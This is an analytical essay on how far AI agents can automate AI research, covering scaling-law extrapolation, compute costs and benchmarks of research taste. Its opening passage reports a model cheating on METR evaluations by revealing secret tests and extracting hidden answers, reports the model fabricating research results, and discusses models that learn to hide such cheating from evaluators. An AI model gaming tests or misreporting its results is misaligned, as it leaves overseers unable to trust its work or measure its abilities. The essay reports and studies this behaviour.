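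Cheating can become common enough to make a measurement useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such cases:

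| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR regards none of these as a reliable measure of the model's ability. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be fixable. In an account of the model quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that Sol has cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

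Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using one. At Anthropic, however, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than it would have taken to think of them. Their problem had a clear score, though, and they could test the methods on new data. They expect checking to become harder if companies reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but nobody can understand.

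METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A company has the same problem whenever it trains agents to report their research honestly, because a drop in inflated results could mean that the agents are inflating less or that they are hiding it better.

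### What changes as the task opens up

All of these tasks have a score, so having a score cannot explain why an agent far outperforms a skilled person on the speed test but achieves 15% of a human team's gain on InnovationEval. The two tasks differ in four other ways.

| | Speeding up a training program | Inventing a post-training method |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Different ways of writing one computation | Any change to the data, the reward or the rule for learning |
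| Noise | Small, and cheap to average out | Large enough for reruns to look like progress |
| Cost per trial | One short run on an ordinary processor | A training run on GPUs |
| Need for a new idea | Low, since known tricks go a long way | High, since the task asks for a technique that beats strong existing ones |

The size of the search space matters because most ideas in a large one are worthless. An agent speeding up a program can measure which part is slow and start there. No comparable measurement shows which part of a training method is weak, so an agent may use up its budget on ideas that cannot work.

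Noise and cost make each other worse. Suppose an agent runs two versions of a method $n$ times each, and the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To be reasonably confident of a true difference $d$, it wants $d$ to be at least two standard errors:

$$d \ge 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

One run of each version is enough to show that a rewrite makes a program 30% faster when timings vary by 1%. But if a new training method adds one point and scores vary by one point, the agent needs eight runs of each version to detect the gain. At an assumed 50 GPU-hours a run, testing that one idea would take 800 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of the InnovationEval budget. Detecting a half-point gain would take 32 runs of each version and exceed the whole budget. Rerunning one version and keeping the best score takes far less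 compute, which may be part of why both agents did it.

These figures help explain why agents succeeded on weak-to-strong supervision, which was also an open problem that needed new ideas. Each training run took less than two hours on small models, the agents could score their results as often as they wanted, and existing methods had closed less than a quarter of the gap. An agent could therefore see a real improvement quickly, even without carefully repeating its runs. The agents on InnovationEval had a stronger baseline, so any improvement was likely to be smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

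The need for a new idea is the hardest of the four to isolate. Even models with knowledge of SDPO fell short, so ideas were not the only obstacle, but it is unclear how much of the remaining difficulty came from the compute budget and how much from poor decisions about what to run next. Giving the agents ten times as many GPU-hours on the same task would help to separate these two causes. If they then matched SDPO, the main obstacle would have been the limit on computing power, as the critics who stress it would expect. Poor judgement would have been the main obstacle if the agents used the extra hours to rerun the same useless methods.

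## Whether small experiments show what works in large training runs

Agents did best in these tests when each experiment was short and the model was small, but AI companies mostly want to improve much larger models. If gains on small models usually carry over to larger ones, researchers can get fast feedback about frontier AI from short experiments. Otherwise, the agents are mainly learning how to train small models.

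### Extending a curve

Laboratories try not to rely on a single proxy experiment. They train a series of models, each with several times as much computing as the last, and extend the curve of their losses to the size they plan to build. This works because loss falls with computing in a regular way, known as a scaling law:

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the computing used for training. $E$ is a floor that no amount of computing can lower, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The number $a$ sets how far above the floor a method starts, and $b$ sets how quickly it approaches the floor. On a graph with logarithmic scales, $L-E$ forms a straight line, so a few small runs are enough to draw it. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, these laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude. Researchers can therefore use small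 training runs to predict the loss of a very large one.

Suppose a researcher compares two network designs, A and B. Let $C=1$ be the billion-parameter run from the document-order project, which took 83 GPU-hours. The frontier training run described earlier is then about 500,000. Suppose the true curves are

$$L_A = 1.8 + 1.00\,C^{-0.10} \qquad L_B = 1.8 + 1.05\,C^{-0.11}$$

| Computing (small run = 1) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better design |
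|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.385 | 3.543 | A |
| 0.1 | 3.059 | 3.153 | A |
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.850 | A |
| 10,000 | 2.198 | 2.181 | B |
| 500,000 | 2.069 | 2.048 | B |

A does better than B in all three small tests, but their curves cross at about 130 times the size of the largest test. In the frontier run, B could match A's result with less than half the compute.

The researcher could predict this only by looking at the whole series of tests. B's loss above the floor is 10% higher than A's in the smallest test, 7% higher in the next and 5% higher in the third. If both designs had the same $b$, that percentage would not change. The forecast still depends on a difference of 0.01 between the two values of $b$, and on a floor that the researcher has to estimate from the same few runs.

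A well-known extrapolation did go wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide computing between parameters and training text, and concluded that parameters should grow much faster than text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis more carefully and with larger models. They found that both should grow at the same rate, so a model trained with a hundred times more computing should have ten times more parameters and ten times more text. This is called Chinchilla scaling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate that the two rules perform about equally well within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but diverge beyond it. At the amounts of computing used in 2023, the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same loss.

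### Gains that carry over

Some improvements can be tested without extrapolating the loss from small runs to large ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pre-training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed negligible compute to develop, typically because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. A faster kernel that gives the right output will not make a large model worse, though measuring the time it saves may still take many machines. ZeRO, a method for dividing the data of a training run among GPUs, needed few operations to develop but used a cluster as powerful as about 50 H100s, a common data-centre GPU.

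Other improvements give the same proportional gain at every model size. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fits the same exponents to every optimiser and treats a change of optimiser like a change in the amount of training text. If a better optimiser makes each token as useful as 1.2 tokens were before, it does so for a large model too, and a small test can measure the gain. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found a roughly constant gap between Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, and an older optimiser. But Wen, Hall and colleagues compared optimisers and found that the advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, so a laboratory should probably check even these gains at several sizes.

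Settings from small experiments can carry over to large training runs if researchers adjust them for size. The best learning rate falls as models grow, so copying it from a small model could spoil a large one. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that tests network designs, compares several published rules for adjusting settings. For a hundredfold increase in computing, a rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek lowers the learning rate to 56% of its old value and raises the batch size, the amount of text processed between updates to the model, 4.5-fold. A rule from Porian and colleagues lowers the learning rate to 44% and raises the batch size fivefold. An agent that knew either rule would start its search close to the best settings. In one set of tests, *ArchSpace* starts a search from its own predictions.

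### Gains that depend on size

Reinforcement learning recipes are harder to test on small models, because a model learns little from problems it never solves. With 16 attempts at a problem, a small model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once, while a larger model that succeeds one time in five has a 97% chance. A good recipe could therefore look useless on the small model and work well on the larger one. A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, may also fail at small scale and succeed at large scale.

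Large runs also fail in ways that small ones do not. Companies usually fix ordinary bugs in small runs first, but those runs can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once per million GPU-hours, it has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in a run of 83 GPU-hours, but would occur about 43 times in a run of 43 million. Some techniques are valuable mainly because they prevent problems during training. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, saves only a modest amount of computing but makes training more stable. An agent that keeps only changes that lower the loss in a five-minute run might discard such a technique.

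Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much past progress depended on size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from a statistical model of hundreds of past language models. The statistical model left out changes in the exponents because they seemed to have contributed very little.

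Gundlach and colleagues swapped out the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the network design that the Transformer replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts 21.7. An agent that tests twenty changes separately and expects their gains to multiply could therefore overestimate the combined gain.

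They then trained LSTMs and Transformers over a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. When they extended the curves to the budgets of 2023, the gap grew to 352 times. With the better division between parameters and text, and the smaller improvements, the total came to 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

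$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 0.88$$

By this measure, two changes whose value grew with scale produced 88% of the progress they could account for, with the Transformer alone contributing 72%. This suggests that, for general training up to 2023, rare design changes mattered far more than small engineering steps, although Clark and Anthropic describe progress as mostly such steps. But the count covers only the computing saved in training, and some small engineering steps made the larger runs possible.

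The numbers are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about $10^{17}$ operations, so the forecast for 2023 extends the curves to more than 100,000 times as much compute. The forecast therefore depends on the kind of extrapolation that the results call into question. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. Even so, the gap between the two designs widened within the range they tested.

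### Cheap to discover, expensive to confirm

Even if most of the gains appear at large scale, Barnett found that discovering them often did not require large experiments. All the models in the original Transformer paper together took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which the GPU from the document-order project could do in 28 hours. About half of the 36 innovations used less computing than training GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

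The two findings are compatible. The Transformer was already far ahead of the LSTM at 2017 budgets, and its lead then grew. Small experiments showed which design was better but underestimated its advantage at larger scale. They do more harm when a new method does worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, because researchers then discard the better method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such methods exist. Barnett's catalogue would contain few of them even if there are many, because it includes only published methods that a large developer adopted.

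Barnett's figures also leave out most failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming that a method still helps at scale. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations, or about 700,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly all the computing that the team with 1,000 GPUs had for a month.

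Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show what this could mean for automated research. Let $A$ be the quality of a company's methods and $T$ its training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals $A \times T$. They consider an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $T$ is 100 and agents raise $A$ from 50 to 1,000. Capability rises 20-fold under the usual assumption, but under the alternative it only doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000, until the company buys more computing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading of the history. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected computing to keep growing. With a fixed supply of GPUs, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

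### Agents' discoveries on larger models

Few studies have tested agents' improvements on larger models, and the results are mixed. Fortune (2026) reports an early success in which Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger language model, which then trained 11% faster. That model was still fairly small, so the test doesn't show whether the changes would also help in a frontier run.

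Improvements to the software around a model seem to carry over too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes an agent that repeatedly improved its own harness, the program that organises a model's attempts at a task. This 2026 paper used the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash to choose the improvements, then tried the final harness with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, one of two benchmarks, the gains carried over well, and Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness beat Fable 5 with the old one. Gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, which consists of machine learning competitions, and Fable 5's score barely changed. Testing this did not require training a larger model, so harnesses are a good candidate for the kind of progress Davidson has in mind, which needs no large experiments.

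Training recipes gave a less encouraging result. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters to sort pictures into ten categories, then tuned one with 22 million parameters and a hundred categories. The first classifier's accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points when the agent stopped training it on blends of two pictures, but the same blending raised the second's accuracy by 0.77 points. The number of categories changed along with the size, so size may not be the main cause. Still, the agent carried its old settings over without noticing that they might no longer apply, and retested them only after a person prompted it. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change, which an agent could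 do routinely.

*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) instead trains agents to extrapolate from experiments that use little compute to ones that use much more. In one of its tasks, the small networks have 22 to 24 layers and the large ones 34 to 36, so the agent cannot copy the best small design and has to learn a principle, such as how to trade a network's width against its depth. Before this training, the agent tended to choose the narrowest network available at either size.

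All of these models are far below frontier scale, as are those in most other public evidence. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), in which agents post-train a model with 30 billion parameters, points out that public demonstrations of automated research mostly use models with about 124 million. At that size, a failed attempt uses little compute, so an agent can try again. In frontier post-training, one attempt may occupy a cluster for weeks. In one of the few tests closer to that scale, Anthropic failed to reproduce its agents' weak-to-strong method on a production model.

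### The price of a full-size test

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data, the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The figure covers hardware and energy for the run itself. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year across 45 frontier models.

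Frontier runs have also become longer, but there is an economic limit to their length. Hardware and methods improve while a model trains, and a run that starts later can use the better versions. Suppose they improve together at a rate of $g$ per year, and a run that must finish by a fixed date starts $d$ years before it. The amount of effective training is then proportional to

$$d\,e^{-gd}$$

which is largest when $d = 1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware, for the same money, 1.35-fold. That makes $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$, so the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though its 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. At the growth rate of 1.4-fold a year mentioned earlier, its central estimate implies runs of seven or eight months at the end of 2026.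 This is a trend, and individual companies' runs may be much shorter.

A company can't test many ideas this way, so it spends heavily on finding out beforehand what will work. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing about equally between research and serving users in 2025. If final runs took a tenth of the research half, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of OpenAI's computing, and other research used about 45%. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on both, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

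The 45% is an upper limit on the share that went to experiments, because it includes generating training text and training models that OpenAI never released. It also includes what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which are experimental runs that prepare for the final one. If experiments on tiny models could answer every question, companies would have little reason to pay for such runs. Denain and Wu suggest that leading companies spend so much on experiments because they have to discover which ideas work at scale, while followers can copy what they find. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not.

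Tests close to full size may have become somewhat easier to run. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 did not follow that pattern, while the company's total compute kept growing. Epoch AI observed that this left more compute relative to the size of a training run, though it expected the runs to start growing again.

### Small models and frontier models

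Feedback is fastest and most trustworthy when the full-size test costs little, as it does for kernels, prompts, harnesses and the post-training of models that will stay small. In *Athanor* (2026), agents carried out a complete post-training project for about $12,000 in GPU time and model use, and the main remaining limit was the variety of their ideas. Feedback is next best for learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, because tests at a few sizes usually show the trend. For a new network design, a reinforcement learning recipe that only works on capable models, or a combination of twenty changes, a company may not learn the result until it trains something close to the final model.

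Clark expects, with good reason, that agents will train a small model from start to finish before they do the same for a frontier model. An agent can train a small model, look at the result and start again. For a frontier model, it has to commit hundreds of millions of dollars based on an extrapolation from smaller runs, and then keep the run going when something breaks that never broke before.

Human researchers also have to extrapolate from small experiments to large runs. Slow large runs therefore limit how much agents can speed up frontier research more than they limit how much of the work agents can take over. To take over the largest runs, agents would have to be at least as good as senior staff at judging which small results to trust, a skill those staff learned partly from earlier large runs. A company could train agents on its records of those runs, but it has done far fewer large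 runs than five-minute experiments, and many of the lessons may concern models much smaller than the next one.

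## Whether AI systems can choose good experiments and good problems

Deciding which small results to trust takes judgement, as does most of the research that people at AI companies still do themselves. Critics of early automation expect this work to be automated last, because no program can check whether a judgement was good. In 2026, several research groups nonetheless tried to measure the quality of such judgements.

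Many people use "research taste" to mean two different skills, experimental taste and problem choice. For example, an agent studying the order of training documents needs experimental taste to design good runs, and problem choice to decide whether the topic deserves the time at all. An agent with only experimental taste could spend its whole budget on a question that nobody needs answered.

### Experiments on a problem that somebody else has set

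*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents the most direct test of experimental taste so far. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but the test does not cover picking problems. The test consists of eight machine learning tasks, kept private so that no model can learn the answers in training. The tasks include selecting training text, fine-tuning a model, predicting human preferences, and making a model resist hostile prompts.

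Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to remove the advantage a model would normally get from writing better code. The model under test acts as the researcher and only describes experiments in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports back. The researcher uses the report to plan the next experiment, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 GPU-hours. The researcher sees its scores on a validation set, but its final result is its score on hidden test data.

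Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked within the same limits as the models and through the same coding agent, which was not told whether a person or a model was instructing it. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

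Jaffe and Sherburn published one task because they did not use it, and it closely resembles the document-order project. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and decide in what order a small model will read them. The score is the model's average loss across the languages, with each counting equally. But the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to decide whether that is worthwhile, whether to remove menus and spam before training, and which of these questions to test first. By the formula $6ND$, one run takes less than a thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter run, so a mistake wastes little compute.

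The main result is a number called the compute multiplier. Suppose the best expert needs all 40 GPU-hours to reach a final score, and a model reaches the same score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is then 40/20, or 2. In general,

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing each needed to reach the score $s$, and $s$ is the lower of the two final scores. If the model finishes behind, at a score the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Because each attempt uses one GPU and runs one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware. A company can't assume that it would also need only half as many GPUs.

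Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so on average it needed less than half the experts' GPU time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored above 1, but their intervals include 1. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

### Faster progress to similar scores

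The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that, it took 14 months to double. Final scores have not accelerated in this way. They have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

Four models show how both trends can be true.

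| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier and the final score both roughly doubled from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier nearly tripled while the score rose by only 13%. Researchers find most of the improvement in the early hours of a task, so a small gain in score near the experts' level corresponds to many GPU-hours. Part of the multiplier's acceleration may therefore come from the models having reached the flat part of the curve of score against compute, where the same gain in score raises the multiplier more.

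A company that is short of GPUs should still care about the compute multiplier, since its researchers spend much of their time waiting for results. The slower trend in final scores is the better guide for a company that wants to achieve results nobody has achieved before.

The test also supports Davidson's argument that AI systems can get more research out of a fixed supply of GPU-hours by thinking more. With the same 40 hours, Claude Opus 5 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty interval includes no gain.

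### Taste, or skill at raising a number

Every one of these tasks comes with a number to improve, so one could object that TasteVal measures skill at optimising a metric rather than taste. Jaffe and Sherburn make much of this case themselves. They built the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, so scoring has little noise and usually takes under ten minutes. They attribute progress on the test mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", which means tuning settings and adapting known methods. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, similarly classes TasteVal with tests that give the agent its problem.

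Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access label 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None of these solutions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts didn't invent any components either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. The test therefore can't show whether people are more inventive than models, perhaps because 40 GPU-hours leave little room for invention.

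In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, the validation data and all scores on four tasks, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The compute multiplier of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never worked under these conditions, so it is unclear how much worse they would have done.

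This result partly answers the objection that models can only improve a score they are given. Without one, they built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often assembled public data that it expected to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5 did almost four times as well without a metric as Opus 4.5 did with one.

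The experts still handled noise better. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. An agent with these habits could easily mistake the luckiest of 100 document orders for a real improvement. Fable 5.1's lead over the experts might shrink or disappear on a noisier problem than these eight.

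### Next steps in real research sessions

Most research at a company has no clear score. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models read the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the human's step or the model's was better.

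Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, were preferred 51% of the time, compared with 64% for those from Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026.

The choice of moments favours the models heavily, because Anthropic picked them for the weakness of the human decision. Even a mediocre alternative will often beat a step that is already known to have gone wrong. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that detours make up a share $q$ of a researcher's decisions and strong moves make up the rest. With Anthropic's two figures, the model's suggestion would be better in a share

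$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

of all decisions. This exceeds one half only if $q$ is above 68%, and experienced researchers presumably do not go astray that often.

The judge could also bias the results, because it is a Claude model and may prefer suggestions that resemble what it would have written. It gave the models low marks at the strong moments, so it does not always favor Claude, but a smaller preference could remain. It also had results only for the human's step, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. Some of the suggestions it preferred might have led to detours too. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by having the coding agent run the experiments.

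The improvement between November and April is more informative than either percentage because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the 13-point rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Other models are not especially good at such decisions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models from several companies on decisions in engineering and research projects, and they were right about 51% of the time on the research decisions.

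### Which proposals experienced researchers prefer

Choosing the next step in a debugging session still means working within a problem that someone has set. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to measuring whether models can choose problems. It tested whether they can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Each proposal contains a problem, research questions and an approach, so judging it means deciding whether the questions matter and whether the approach would answer them.

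Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read and scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another answering the same question, researchers outside that pair agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time.

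The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the human researchers' choice 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most of them may have done no better than chance. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to concentrate on the content of a proposal and pay little attention to how well it answered the question. Some of the errors occurred because the models often favored the better answer instead. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this mistake is harder to make, Fable 5 scored 69%.

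### What agreement among experts can establish

Nobody has carried out these projects, so the 77% measures agreement and not success. If two experts judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 77% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.87$, and the original 53% to $p \approx 0.62$. This calculation makes the experts look better than the agreement figures do, but it assumes that their errors are independent. All ten researchers came from a single fellowship programme and a single research centre. If they learned the same mistaken idea about which techniques work, they would agree and still be wrong.

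Agreement does show that a preference is more than one person's whim, which is a minimum requirement for training or testing a model on it. Baig and colleagues also used recordings of the discussions to study why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, so those disagreements are weak evidence of different taste. In 23% they made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could eventually show who was right. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and it's hard to see what experiment would settle that.

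Choosing pairs for high agreement removes the close decisions, where good judgement might matter most. It also gives more weight to people who are often confident, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the benchmark's answers. A model that disagrees with that researcher may have poor judgement or just different priorities.

Experts' opinions of an idea can also change once someone tries it. Kanke describes earlier studies in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

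### Letting agents choose what to study

Kanke tested how well AI models judge experiments before the results are known. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For almost every paper, each model proposed five small experiments alone and another five as a team of copies of itself. The models predicted the results and ranked each set of five by how much the experiments deserved further work. Separate coding agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last.

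AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. About 66% of the experiments extended the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. Agents also tended to choose similar experiments. For one paper, the four larger models all began by checking the same argument in the same way, whether they worked alone or in teams.

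The agents' rankings of their own experiments added little. An agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well as its first choice. AI models made all of these judgements. Kanke had no human baseline, so people might rank their own ideas no better. AI companies still seem to have been cautious. Kanke cites a METR review of four leading companies, covering February and March 2026, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

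In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

The models' main weakness seems to be in finding a workable way to pursue a promising direction, rather than in recognising one. They often proposed the same problems as the human researchers, for the same reasons, but rarely the same approach or research plan. A proposal without a human counterpart could still be a good idea that everyone else had missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without telling them who had written each one. Those that matched no human paper were rated lowest.

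Still, naming a problem that a field already works on is easier than knowing which of its problems matter, and many researchers can work on an unimportant one. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models the results of a paper and two possible next directions, one recommended by its authors and one taken from a similar paper. Depending on the model, the models chose the recommended direction in both orders of presentation for 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair in only one order chose it 61% of the time. Trehan and Chopra treat the recommendation as a reference point and do not assume that it was correct. A program with no research taste, which picked whichever option was closer in wording and meaning to the paper, would have chosen the recommended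 direction in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the models.

### The same models on different tests

The results appear to conflict. The best model beats experts on TasteVal but trails them on TASTE, and on Anthropic's sessions, which side does better depends on which moments one picks. The choice of models does not explain the conflict, because several models were tested on both TasteVal and TASTE.

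| Model | Compute multiplier on TasteVal | Agreement with researchers on TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose more than tenfold, while agreement with the safety researchers did not rise. TASTE's margin of error could hide a modest improvement, but not one close to tenfold. Opus 4.5's results also show how much better Anthropic's choice of moments makes a model look. The model beat the researchers' detours 51% of the time, yet it had only about an eighth of the experts' efficiency on TasteVal.

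Feedback probably accounts for much of the difference. On TasteVal, a model soon sees the result of a poor choice and can choose again, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt. On TASTE, a model chooses once and never learns what would have happened. Anthropic's sessions fall in between, since the model has the evidence from earlier steps but makes only one suggestion. Efficiency fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric, which fits this explanation.

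TasteVal scores answers against hidden data, so a model can beat the experts. TASTE scores agreement with ten researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The low scores on TASTE are therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than the high scores on TasteVal are of good judgement. The claim that judgement resists automation now looks wrong for choosing experiments, at least where experiments are quick and their results can be scored. For choosing problems, researchers have little to test a model against except one another's opinions.

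Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether the two skills improve together. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research might speed up. This raised from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which improving taste is enough on its own to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste. The results of the models that took both tests don't support that assumption.

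## How mathematics, laboratory science and social science compare

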